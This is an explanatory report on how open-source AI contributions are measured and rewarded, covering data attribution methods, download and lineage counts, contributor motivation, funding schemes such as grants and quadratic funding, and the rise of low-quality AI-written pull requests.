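Exact Shapley values require a trained model for every possible collection of datasets. There are 7 collections for three datasets, and more than 4 million for datasets from 22 health centres. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders in which to add the datasets. For each order, they add one dataset at a time, retrain after each, and stop when the score is close to that of the full collection, counting the remaining datasets as adding nothing. They then average each dataset's contribution over many orders. This works for small classifiers, but a language model's developer can rarely afford to repeat the main training run even once.

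*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) shows how to estimate Shapley values during a single run. Most other methods for large models are forms of data attribution, which estimates how particular training documents affected particular outputs. These methods typically use gradients, which describe how the model's error on a piece of text would change if each weight changed slightly. If a training document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. Influence functions refine this comparison by accounting for how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. Calculating that curvature exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC and TRAK.

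The standard check on these estimates is to compare them with real retraining:

1. Draw a few hundred random halves of the training data.
2. Train a model on each half, several times over, because chance affects every run.
3. For each half, add up the attribution scores of its documents to predict how well the model will do on a given text.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

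Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small 20 times on each of 400 different halves of a Wikipedia dataset, for 8,000 runs in all. EK-FAC scored 0.464 when they averaged its estimates over ten models and compared them with five runs per half. Chance variation between runs explains little of the shortfall, because correcting for it with their formula raises the score only to about 0.48. Their main advance is that their corrections reproduce the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth as many runs. But the larger version of Qwen 3.8-Max has about 20,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, which has 124 million, and nobody is going to retrain it thousands of times to check an attribution method.

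Researchers can also test attribution methods by teaching a model facts that it could have learned from only one place. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents responsible. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, although the invented names made the documents easier to find this way.

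Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging scores over a whole document, which hides the effect of the few words that state the fact. The usual measure of error also gives very small gradients for words that the model already predicts confidently, and these are often the words that matter. The share of the right documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points with a different error measure and only the highest-scoring words. Finding the right documents is still easier than measuring how much each one contributed.

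Adding up scores for individual documents can also misstate what they contribute together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with four groups of data and a model that succeeds only if it has group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Groups 1 and 3 are therefore enough for success, but groups 1 and 2 are not. By symmetry each group gets a quarter of the credit, so adding the scores gives both pairs the same value.

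Other comparisons also found weaknesses in attribution methods. In *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), no method was best on every task, and simpler baselines were competitive. In *DataDignity* (2026), source-finding methods that worked on plain questions often failed when the questions were indirect or contained irrelevant text. Attribution scores can suggest which documents to inspect, but they are too unreliable to use for dividing money. A project with a handful of data suppliers doesn't need them if fine-tuning its model takes little compute. With five hospitals, for example, there are only 31 combinations of datasets, and the project can train a model on each.

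### What a download counts

The most common measure for a finished model is downloads. A model may consist of many files, so Hugging Face counts requests for only certain files, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that download figures are "not deduplicated by user", so the totals don't show how many people made the requests. A company's test server that fetches a model 100 times a day can add 3,000 downloads a month. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, notes that requests for a file's details also count.

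Dataset download counts are slightly better protected against inflation. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all downloads from one IP address within five minutes count as one. A script that downloaded a dataset every six minutes could still add 240 downloads a day.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that bots and automated tests inflate download counts most for small models. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models it tracked from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other developers combined. Download counts can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. The report argues that the overall trends agree with other evidence of use. That seems right for comparing countries, but the measures disagree about which developer leads. Qwen is far ahead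 in downloads, while DeepSeek led among open models on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for its customers.

Likes are another possible measure. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that of 967,002 Hugging Face models that were at least six months old and over 300 megabytes, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Among those, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was 0.36. Quantised (compressed) models made up 31% of the less-liked group but 15% of the most-liked. When models were grouped by downloads instead, the shares hardly differed. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download quantised versions for convenience but don't think of them as separate works to like.

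### The contributor with 179 models

Gao Xuetian, an algorithm engineer, shows why it is hard to credit this kind of work. In 2024 Gao wanted to run Qwen1.5 locally, but the quantised version available at the time kept printing exclamation marks. Gao fine-tuned the model and shared the result on ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face. By November 2026 Gao had published 179 fine-tuned and quantised models there, with more than 7.2 million downloads, according to Wu Keqin, Zhou Xuhui and colleagues (2026), in *Open Source: How Did It Take Centre Stage in the AI Era?*

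The models average about 40,000 downloads each, though a few popular ones may account for most of the total. The number of models is a poor measure of contribution, because one person can quantise the same model at several levels of precision and publish each version separately. The downloads are better evidence that people found the work useful, but most of what they downloaded was the work of the original models' developers.

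Credit could be divided using the Shapley value, which averages what each contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could be made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty model is worth 6 points to people who run it at home, the repaired version is worth 10, and the repair is worth nothing without the model. If the model comes first, it adds 6 and the repair adds 4. If the repair comes first, it adds nothing and the model adds 10. The averages are 8 for the original developer and 2 for the person who repaired it. Counting downloads of the repaired version would give the repairer all the credit. Leave-one-out, which credits each contribution with the value lost by removing it, would give 10 and 4, which add up to more than the total value of 10. In practice nobody has these numbers, but a project could still test each derivative against its parent and report the improvement.

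### Counting descendants

Another measure is how many models other people derive from a given one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped these relationships for 1.86 million Hugging Face models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). One of their family trees begins with IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 18 direct derivatives, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, yet the tree contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Counting only direct derivatives would miss most of IBM's influence, but counting all 146 would credit IBM with a great deal of other people's work.

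How models rank also depends on what is counted. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most direct derivatives, but a small model for detecting explicit images had the most downloads.

These trees depend on what uploaders declare. They can leave out a model's parent to make the model look more original, or name a famous parent to attract attention. About a third of the models have no model card, and cards tend to get shorter and more formulaic further down a family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to infer the trees, but assumes that no intermediate model is missing. This assumption can fail because people can delete models from a public site or never publish them.

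Counts of derivative models also depend on how a derivative is defined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. This excludes a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, even though it may depend on that model just as much. Lambert and Brand leave out copies repackaged for home use and require more than five downloads, but spam still got past their filter and distorted the figures for June 2024. Leaving out repackaged copies prevents double counting of popular models, but it would also remove much useful work by people who, like Gao, make models easier to run.

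Alibaba's own totals for Qwen show that downloads and derivatives can grow at different rates. In April 2026, ModelScope's report *The Global Value and Practice of the Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credited Qwen with over 1 billion downloads and 200,000 derivatives. Wu Keqin and colleagues report that by November, Alibaba's chairman was giving figures of over 4 billion downloads and 330,000 derivatives. Downloads had roughly quadrupled, while derivatives had risen by about two-thirds. Automated downloads, more people using Qwen without modifying it, or a change in which sites Alibaba counted could account for some of the difference.

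### Places on a leaderboard

Leaderboards rank models by quality instead of use. On Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating. A model's rank depends on which other models are included and on the scoring rules. In May 2025 Arena began adjusting for writing style by default, and Lambert and Brand had to add 59.2 points to earlier ratings to make them comparable. Without this adjustment, a model could appear to have improved by that much with no change to its weights. On the usual rating scale, a gap that size means the higher-rated model wins about 58% of the time.

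Developers can also inflate their results by training on test questions, or by entering many versions and reporting only the best score. A fine-tuned model may rank highly mainly because its parent model was good. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that knowing a model's lineage helps to predict its performance. A model's gain over its parent on questions that neither developer has seen is therefore more informative than its rank for crediting a contributor.

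### Credit for tests and computing time

The number of questions in a test is a poor measure of its worth, because anyone can pad a test with near-duplicates. A test on which every model gets full marks may once have been important but no longer helps anyone choose between models. It is more useful to record which projects run a test, which faults it reveals, and whether anyone fixes them. Yu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, exposed the failure on repeated facts and helped them find a remedy, which also improved results on another team's older benchmark.

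The obvious unit for computing time is the GPU hour, one graphics processor running for one hour. ModelScope says it has made more than 100 million GPU hours available for free, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running for a year. But a new chip can do far more in an hour than an old one, and people may not use all the hours offered. A fairer record would give the type of chip, the hours used and what people produced with them.

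Leave-one-out is especially misleading for donated computing. If a training run needs both a donated computer and a team of researchers, removing either one loses the whole model, so each gets all the credit. The Shapley value would split the credit equally, but only because it counts the whole team as one player. If the team were counted as ten people, all essential, the computer owner's share would fall from a half to one-eleventh. It is simpler to acknowledge the amount of computing supplied separately than to convert it into a share of the result.

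Sharing results that took a lot of computing to produce is also a contribution, and others can reuse them. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) tested its compressed gradients on results from 100 retraining subsets that the Kronfluence project had already published, which avoided repeating that work. Vary and colleagues have also published their results from 28,000 training runs.

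## Rewarding contributors with money, academic credit and recognition

The people who run a project can use their evaluations of contributions to decide whom to pay, grade or thank. Whether a reward leads to more work depends partly on why people contribute. A reward that motivates an employee may have little effect on a student and might even discourage a volunteer.

### Why people contribute

Researchers have studied developers' motives for more than 20 years, with conflicting results. In 2005 Lakhani and Wolf found that feeling creative was the strongest driver of developers' effort. A year later Roberts and colleagues found that pay and status raised contributions to the Apache projects, while enjoyment and other intrinsic motives did not.

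Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, collected 41 studies to see which findings are well supported. Their main analysis combines 178 correlations from 29 separate samples totaling 9,632 people. Eighteen samples come from open-source software and the rest from similar settings, such as citizen science and crowdsourcing contests. They analyzed effort, meaning the hours people work or the contributions they make, separately from the stated intention to keep contributing, because earlier researchers often mixed up the two.

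| Factor | Correlation with effort | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of belonging to the community | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Reputation | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Money | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Skill, and confidence in it | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Enjoyment | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Altruism | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Needing the software, or returning help | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Career and learning | 0.11 | 0.22 |

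These correlations with effort are weak. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation, and the results differed a lot between studies. Enjoyment, belonging and altruism predict what people plan to do much better than what they actually do. Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest this is partly because an employer sets aside hours for the work, while a volunteer has to find them. But the evidence that the gap between plans and action is wider for intrinsic motives than for others depends partly on one dissertation with an unusually high correlation.

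Together, the intrinsic motives (enjoyment, belonging and altruism) had a correlation of 0.21 with effort, and the extrinsic ones (reputation, career and money) had a correlation of 0.28. The difference isn't significant, so a project can't count on enthusiasm to produce more work than pay does. Enthusiasm might still produce better work. This analysis covers only the quantity of work, and earlier research found that incentives predict quantity better than quality.

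Reputation seems to matter mainly where other people can see it. The desire for a reputation had a correlation of 0.35 with effort on platforms that display points, ranks or badges and no correlation on platforms without them, though only three samples came from the latter. The Alibaba trial fits this pattern. Zhao and colleagues saw existing contributors become more active after the company published a ranking. Omidmand and Nosratabadi propose a cleaner test that would randomly show or hide the contribution counts on users' profiles.

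### Does payment drive out voluntary work?

Many people in open source worry that money will spoil a volunteer community. The theory behind this worry, motivation crowding, holds that people who feel controlled by a reward lose interest in the work itself. They may then do less than before, especially if the pay is small or stops. In experiments outside software, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that paying volunteers reduced their effort. Under the same theory, pay can also increase effort if people take it as a sign of appreciation.

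Omidmand and Nosratabadi tested three predictions of the theory:

- **Enjoyment should matter less where there is money.** Its correlation with effort was 0.10 in settings with rewards and 0.51 in settings without. This looks like crowding out, but three of the four samples without rewards came from a single article, so they don't accept it as a valid test.
- **People who are in it for the money should enjoy the work less.** They enjoyed it slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 across 11 samples.
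- **The effect of money should vary more between studies than the effect of enjoyment.** It varied less.

The analysis found no sign of crowding out, but most of the studies surveyed different people at one time, which can hide it. Suppose a developer rates their enjoyment at 9 out of 10 as a volunteer and 7 after a company hires them, while the average volunteer's rating is 5. The salary has made the work less enjoyable, but a survey would still find that paid developers enjoy it more. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they start being paid. They would also have to check whether unpaid contributors leave when a project starts paying others, since the analysis doesn't cover departures.

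The type of payment probably matters too. Actual pay correlated with effort at 0.34, compared with 0.17 for expecting or wanting money. Pay also mattered more in open-source software than in the other settings, where it was often a contest prize that only the winners received. This suggests that money helps mainly by freeing contributors' time. The fear of crowding out is therefore a poor reason to refuse a maintainer a salary, though it is a better reason to be careful with small payments for single tasks, which are closer to the rewards that caused problems in the older experiments.

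### Who pays, and when

| Reward | Who pays | For what | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | An employer | Time spent on a project | A manager | Regularly, during the work |
| Grant | A government, foundation or company | An agreed programme of work | The funder | Under a contract that comes before the work |
| Bounty | A project, or a user who wants something done | One fix, feature or report of a flaw | Usually a maintainer | After acceptance |
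| Donation | Users, sometimes with matching money from a sponsor | Whatever the donors value | Each donor | At any time, or at the end of a funding round |
| Retroactive funding | Whoever controls the fund | Work that has already proved useful | Voters or officials | After the results are known |
| Course credit | A university, in marks | A student's contribution | The instructor | At the end of the course |

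Domenech Burin (2026) explains in *Measuring the Invisible* that companies have so far been the main source of money for open source. Some pay membership fees to foundations, and many let employees contribute during working hours. Of these rewards, only salaries routinely pay for mentoring or answering questions, because employees don't have to log each act to be paid. But an employer can also change an employee's priorities. When a single company hosts a project, it typically employs the maintainers, controls the intellectual property and has outside contributors sign a licence agreement.

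Donations through services such as GitHub Sponsors come with far fewer conditions. According to Domenech Burin, they are usually small and irregular, and donors have little contact with the project, so the long-term effect of donations is uncertain. Maintainers can't easily give up a job for such unpredictable income.

Contributors who work for a bounty risk not being paid, because when two people fix the same bug, often only one gets the money. Bounties also create unpaid work for the people who check the entries. If a project pays $500 for each genuine security report, but only one report in 20 is genuine and each takes an hour to check, a maintainer spends 20 hours checking for every bounty paid. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in 2026 amid a flood of AI-written reports.

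### Germany's grants for maintenance

The German government launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for work on open-source software that many other programs depend on. It is now the main programme of the Sovereign Tech Agency. Contracts start at €50,000, with no upper limit, and last from 6 to 24 months. The agency also runs a fellowship that pays developers directly.

Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, has tried to estimate what this money changed. The study, published in July 2026, covers 4 of the fund's 187 projects: curl, the Fortran programming language, and the package services PyPI (for Python) and RubyGems (for Ruby). Together they have 12 repositories in the study. The analysis has four steps:

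1. Find repositories that the fund might have supported but didn't. Domenech Burin started from a list of a million critical projects and chose 62 repositories similar to the funded ones in measures such as stars and the number of other programs that depend on them.
2. Count each repository's commits, pull requests, issues, releases and contributors in every quarter since 2015.
3. Project what each funded repository would have done without the money. The method, called generalized synthetic control, finds trends that the unfunded repositories share, works out how closely each funded one followed them before its contract, and extends them forward.
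4. Compare the projection with what happened.

| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged pull requests | +176% | 0.040 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests | +138% | 0.038 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

Domenech Burin concludes that the funding got existing contributors to do more but didn't attract new ones, and that there is no evidence it helped projects clear their backlogs. The estimated effect on the number of contributors is close to zero, which fits the conclusion about new ones. Closed issues are estimated to have more than doubled, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from chance, so it isn't evidence that funding doesn't help with backlogs.

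The significant results are also weaker than they look. Domenech Burin treats them as indicating only the direction of the effects because the uncertainty ranges are wide. With seven outcomes, one or two can easily pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. If the threshold is divided by seven, the simplest correction, only new issues and commits remain significant. More issues could mean more interest or more bugs, and AI-generated reports add noise. More commits are close to what the agency paid for, so they show that the work took place but not that users benefited.

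Funding alone may not have caused the changes. The matching left some differences in popularity between the two groups and didn't account for how vulnerable a project was or what stage it had reached. A project might also seek a grant when it already has a plan and people ready to start, in which case its activity would have risen somewhat anyway. The 12 repositories also aren't independent, since five belong to PyPI, three to RubyGems and three to Fortran.

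The contracts also had different aims. Curl's contract paid for work on 122 known bugs, while PyPI's was mostly for new features, so an average across the two may hide success at either fixing bugs or adding features. Domenech Burin would have preferred to compare funded projects with ones that the agency shortlisted but couldn't afford, but those projects hadn't agreed to the use of their data for research. An outside team with access to the shortlist could run a much stronger test.

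### Matching small donations

A grant agency relies on its own staff or advisers to choose projects. Quadratic funding leaves the choice to donors. A sponsor provides a pool of money and tops up the public's gifts so that each project's total is:

total = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

Here g₁ to gₙ are the individual gifts. One hundred gifts of $1 give a project (100 × 1)², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. One gift of $100 gives it (√100)², or $100, so the sponsor pays nothing. For the same total in gifts, a project with many supporters therefore receives more than one with a few rich supporters.

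The formula is meant to counter the free-rider problem. Someone who helps fund a free library gets only a small part of the benefit, because everyone else who uses it gains too. Under the formula, an extra cent from any of the 100 small donors raises the library's total funding by about a dollar, so a donor who receives only a hundredth of the benefit still has a reason to give.

Sponsors rarely have enough money to pay these amounts in full, so they usually scale them down to fit the pool. Cheating can then take money from other projects. Suppose the owner of another project gives it $100 of their own money through four false accounts, $25 from each. The formula gives (4 × 5)², or $400, compared with $100 for the same money from one account. If the pool is $5,000 and only these two projects share it, the popular library gets $4,853 and the cheat gets $147, plus the original $100 back. Without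 the false accounts, the library would have received the whole pool.

If one person splits a donation equally among n accounts, the total before scaling is n times the money given, so ten accounts would turn the $100 into $1,000. Sponsors can ask donors to prove that they are different people, but this makes giving slower and less private. It also doesn't stop someone from giving four friends $25 each to donate.

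### Paying after the results are known

Retroactive funding rewards work that people have already finished, because it is often easier to agree on which work was useful than on which will be. Optimism, a blockchain project, uses it to support the software around its network. In Retro Funding Round 5, in 2024, voters rewarded contributions to the OP Stack, the open-source code that the network runs on.

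Few voters can judge hundreds of code repositories, so they had trust scores from OpenRank, a reputation system unrelated to X-lab's measure of the same name. Its makers used GitHub records of more than 2,000 organisations and 30,000 repositories to build a network linking developers with the repositories they had interacted with. They then applied a variant of EigenTrust, an algorithm that spreads trust along the links from chosen starting points, in this case the OP Stack's core repositories.

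The basic EigenTrust calculation is similar to PageRank, but a fixed share of the trust returns to the seeds at every step instead of to everyone equally:

t(i) = α × p(i) + (1 − α) × Σ [t(j) × c(j,i)]

Here t(i) is the trust in i, p(i) is i's share of the seed trust, and c(j,i) is the share of j's trust that passes to i. The setting α controls how much the seeds matter and is usually between 0 and 0.5.

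Suppose the only seed is a core repository and α is 0.5. The repository passes three-quarters of its trust to developer X and a quarter to developer Y, in line with their activity. X also works on a small library, and X and the library pass all their trust to each other. Y passes all its trust back to the core repository. The scores settle at 0.53 for the core repository, 0.27 for X, 0.13 for the library and 0.07 for Y. The library gains trust through X even though it isn't directly linked to the seed.

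A thousand false accounts that praise only one another's repositories would score zero because no trust reaches them, which is an advantage over a plain count of supporters. But if a comment on a core repository is enough to earn trust, one false account can leave a comment and pass the trust on to the others. The choice of seeds also favours people close to the core team. The developer of a widely used encryption library could score very low if they had never worked on the OP Stack's code. OpenRank's makers published a web tool that lets anyone choose other seeds and compare the results, which at least makes this bias visible.

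Under its plan for 2026–2028, Beijing will reward commercial products based on good open-source projects if they are the first to meet an important industry's need, Yang Na of Xinhua reported in *Beijing to Put 100 Industry Models into Practical Use* (2025). The reward is a share of what customers paid. A purchase is harder to fake than a vote, although a friendly buyer could still inflate the price. But the reward is for the commercial product, so volunteers who wrote the underlying code may get nothing.

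Retroactive funding also makes contributors wait to be paid. Someone with savings or a salary can work for a year on the chance of a reward, but a student with rent to pay usually can't. Investors could advance the money in return for a share of the reward, but they would then have to predict which work will succeed, and retroactive funding is meant to avoid that problem.

### Credit towards a degree

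Universities can reward students' open-source contributions with course credit, which students need anyway. In *Enjoying the Product but Not Joining the Builders*, Santos, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 122 computing students at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa. Most used open-source software regularly, but only 15 had ever contributed to it. Students ranked coursework first among the things competing for their time, and 58% said that none of their courses required or rewarded contributions. They listed course credit among the things that would help them contribute.

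Academic credit would let students contribute as part of their coursework, which would ease the lack of time that 60% of the surveyed non-contributors named as a barrier. Credit alone wouldn't fix the most common barrier, a lack of specific technical skills, which 73% named. The survey covers only students at one university who chose to respond, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Some instructors have given such credit for years. The University of Illinois' *Free & Open Source Software Contribution* describes a 2018 course in which contributions made up 25% of the grade and the instructor awarded the points. *Gender Influence on Student Teams' Online Communication in Software Engineering Education* (2025) describes a course in which 79 students worked in teams, choosing from three large outside projects known to support newcomers. A presentation on the team's contributions counted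 for 20% of the grade, as did each of two individual essays, one on how successful contributors work and one on the student's own experience.

Grading a presentation makes sense because students don't control when a maintainer merges their work. One contributor in the Hawai'i survey waited six months for about ten lines of code, which is longer than most courses last. If the grade depended on merged pull requests, students would lose marks for a maintainer's delay, and many would plead with maintainers at the end of term.

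Wang and colleagues used X-lab's OpenRank, an automatic score, to assess students' discussions, problem-solving and coding in the East China Normal University course "Open-Source Software Design and Development". They found that the scores agreed with traditional grades. They argue that OpenRank gives a fuller picture of what each student did, and recommend using it together with traditional grades.

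When a student's OpenRank score and grade differ, someone still has to look at the work to see which is right. The score is also awkward for grading because it can fall when a teammate writes more comments, which gives students a reason to comment more and help one another less. It would be safer to use the score to find students whose work the instructor might have overlooked.

Since 2025, academic credit has spread mainly through partnerships with individual projects. The WordPress project, which makes open-source software for building websites, runs a programme called WordPress Credits, in which schools and universities build contributions into their courses. WordPress (2026) reported in November that more than 50 institutions had joined, up from two. The programme saves each university from finding a welcoming project and designing the tasks, but it steers students towards WordPress even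 if other projects need more help. University-wide rules on credit seem rarer, although China's State Council has encouraged universities to recognise open-source work by students and staff.

Other universities offer internships. *Bridging the Skills Gap* (2026), by EELLAK, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, presents the open-source offices of American universities as a model because demand for technology internships far exceeds supply. Interns have more time than students on a course, and a supervisor can vouch for work that doesn't appear in a public record.

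### Awards and points

Recognition is the cheapest reward. The University of Wisconsin–Madison gives annual awards to people who use open practices in their work and inspire others to do so, according to the UW–Madison Open Source Program Office's *Open Awards*. Such an award can honour a mentor whom no formula would identify. But somebody has to notice or nominate that person, and the award helps an academic's career only if a promotion committee takes it seriously.

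A field experiment by Gallus (2017), cited by Omidmand and Nosratabadi, found that symbolic awards made new Wikipedia editors more likely to stay. An experiment is stronger evidence of cause than a survey, but editing an encyclopedia takes much less time than most code contributions, so the effect may not carry over to them.

Points that people can redeem for benefits are a compromise between recognition and money. In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong (2026) proposes them for people who review papers for machine-learning conferences, who get little for doing it well. In Zhong's example, an ordinary review earns 1 point, an emergency review earns 2, and an outstanding reviewer gets 3 more. A reviewer could use 5 points to decline an assigned duty or 100 to register for a conference for free.

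Nobody has tried this yet. At those rates, free registration would take 100 ordinary reviews, so most people would probably spend their points on avoiding work. An open-source project could offer something more useful, such as quicker review of contributors' own pull requests. That would reward reviewing, which projects need and often neglect, without costing money. Someone would still have to judge which reviews were good, or people would write quick, empty ones for the points.

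### Comparing the schemes

The entries in this table are judgements from how each scheme works, not measurements.

| Scheme | Cost of running it | Delay | Work it tends to miss | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Low, beyond the pay itself | Little | Work the employer doesn't need | Look busy |
| Grant | High: applications, contracts, reports | Months before work starts | Small or unexpected repairs | Exaggerate the need |
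| Bounty | High if there are many bad entries | Short after acceptance | Mentoring, routine upkeep | Send many cheap entries |
| Plain donation | Very low | Unpredictable | Software that users never see | Take credit for others' work |
| Quadratic funding | High if donors must prove identity | Until the round ends | Useful but little-known projects | Split one gift among accounts |
| Retroactive funding | High: evidence and voting | Longest | Work with no public record | Trade votes or inflate activity |
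| Course credit | Mostly the instructor's time | Until the end of term | Long-term maintenance | Submit trivial or borrowed work |
| Award | Low | Up to a year | Work nobody nominates | Self-promotion |

A funder who pays after the work is done can judge results instead of promises, but the contributor risks going unpaid. The best time to pay depends on the work. People who maintain a library for running AI models need a steady income, because security holes appear without warning and a volunteer may be too busy to fix them, so a salary or a long grant suits them best. Someone who improves a published model in a few evenings can wait to be paid until other people have tried the result.

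Paying for models retroactively would require a better measure of usefulness than downloads, because people would inflate download counts if payment depended on them. A fund could test each new model against its parent and ask a sample of real users whether they still run it. This costs more per model than counting downloads, so it makes sense only for a shortlist. For most other models, it may only be worth thanking the contributors publicly and correctly recording who made what.

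## AI-written pull requests and how projects filter them

A maintainer has to decide whether to accept a pull request before the project can reward it. Until recently, the number of requests stayed manageable partly because writing a plausible change to an unfamiliar program took hours or days. An AI coding agent can now produce one in minutes, with tests and a confident description, but a maintainer still needs about as long as before to review it.

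Suppose a project receives 40 pull requests a week and each takes 30 minutes to review, for a total of 20 hours. If maintainers merge 4 of them, they spend 5 hours of review per merged change, and a maintainer might have written the change in less time. A filter that removes 24 of the 36 unwanted requests cuts the work to 8 hours, or 2 hours per merge. If the filter also removes one of the 4 good requests, the maintainers spend 7.5 hours and merge 3. They will probably still be pleased with the result, because they never saw the good request that the filter removed.

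### How much the volume has grown

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Somebody accepted each of these requests, so much of the growth could be useful work.

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of strain in 294 popular repositories. They modelled each measure using data from 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025, and compared the projection with what happened. People opened 6.8% more pull requests than expected, which is about 520 extra a week, or fewer than two per repository. The share that maintainers merged fell by only 1%.

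The change was much larger for people who contributed to a repository only once. Maintainers merged roughly two-fifths of their requests instead of the expected half, a relative drop of 18%. But one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra requests, so most of the added reviewing came from repeat contributors.

Afroz and colleagues couldn't observe who used AI and had no comparison group, so something else that changed in 2025 might explain part of the result. Their data also end in December 2025, just before complaints about AI-written pull requests became much more common.

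### What maintainers flag

Maintainers call low-quality AI work "slop", and many put the word in a pull request's title or label when they reject it. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" and "AI spam" in their titles or labels. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests.

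Contributors opened a handful of these pull requests each month until mid-2025. The monthly number reached 50 in October 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026, with slightly fewer in June and July. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 and closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. Only 13.9% of the requests disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

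The flagged requests were usually small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files. Ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools also changed a median of two files, so size is a poor way to spot slop. Two-thirds of the flagged requests linked to an issue they were meant to solve.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed the requests. The table shows the most common reasons, and a request could have more than one.

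| Reason | Requests | Without the two most affected projects |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The sender's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
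| Fix didn't work | 64 | 56 |

The right-hand column matters because two projects supplied 42% of the sample: Click, a Python library for command-line programs, and Hugging Face's Transformers, which many people use to run and train open models. Most of the rejections without a reason came from these two. Raskin and colleagues write that most flagged requests got no reason, but the 439 that got none are only about a quarter of the total.

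The study's main limit is that it covers only pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. The 0.6% merge rate is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, since maintainers rarely merge requests they have just labelled as slop. The sample also leaves out good AI-assisted work, bad work that maintainers missed, and projects that reject slop under another name or delete it. Some of the growth may reflect wider use of the word "slop". Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged requests. This is a minimum count of the projects affected, but it suggests that the problem was still concentrated in a small share of them in mid-2026.

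Miguel de Icaza has had a very different experience maintaining SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs. He estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw in other people's copies of the code hid symptoms without solving the underlying bug, but over the past year the requests have become useful. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) values them as evidence of problems that real users cared enough about to fix, even when the code needs more work.

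This is one maintainer's impression of one library, but it's consistent with the study. SwiftTerm's contributors are mostly people who use it and want something fixed, while a famous project like Transformers also attracts people who want to be able to say they contributed.

### Contributions made for the record

GitHub displays contributors' pictures on a project's page and marks each day's activity on their profiles, and recruiters look at both. This can lead to pull requests like the three Neil (2026) describes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, which corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The sender had contributed almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018, and Claude had made the changes and added itself as co-author. The corrections were right, but the code was full of notes about more important work. Neil concluded that the requests "weren't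 about our project at all" and closed all three without comment.

Fifteen maintainers described the same pattern in a discussion at the EuroPython conference. Some contributors open many requests on well-known projects to build up a profile, which the maintainers called "karma farming", and some want lines for a CV or a way past automated hiring filters. The practice is older than AI, but the maintainers said it now makes up a much larger share of what they receive. Wasser (2026), in *When the Human Disappears*, reports that one of them redid minor fixes by hand to avoid crediting a bot.

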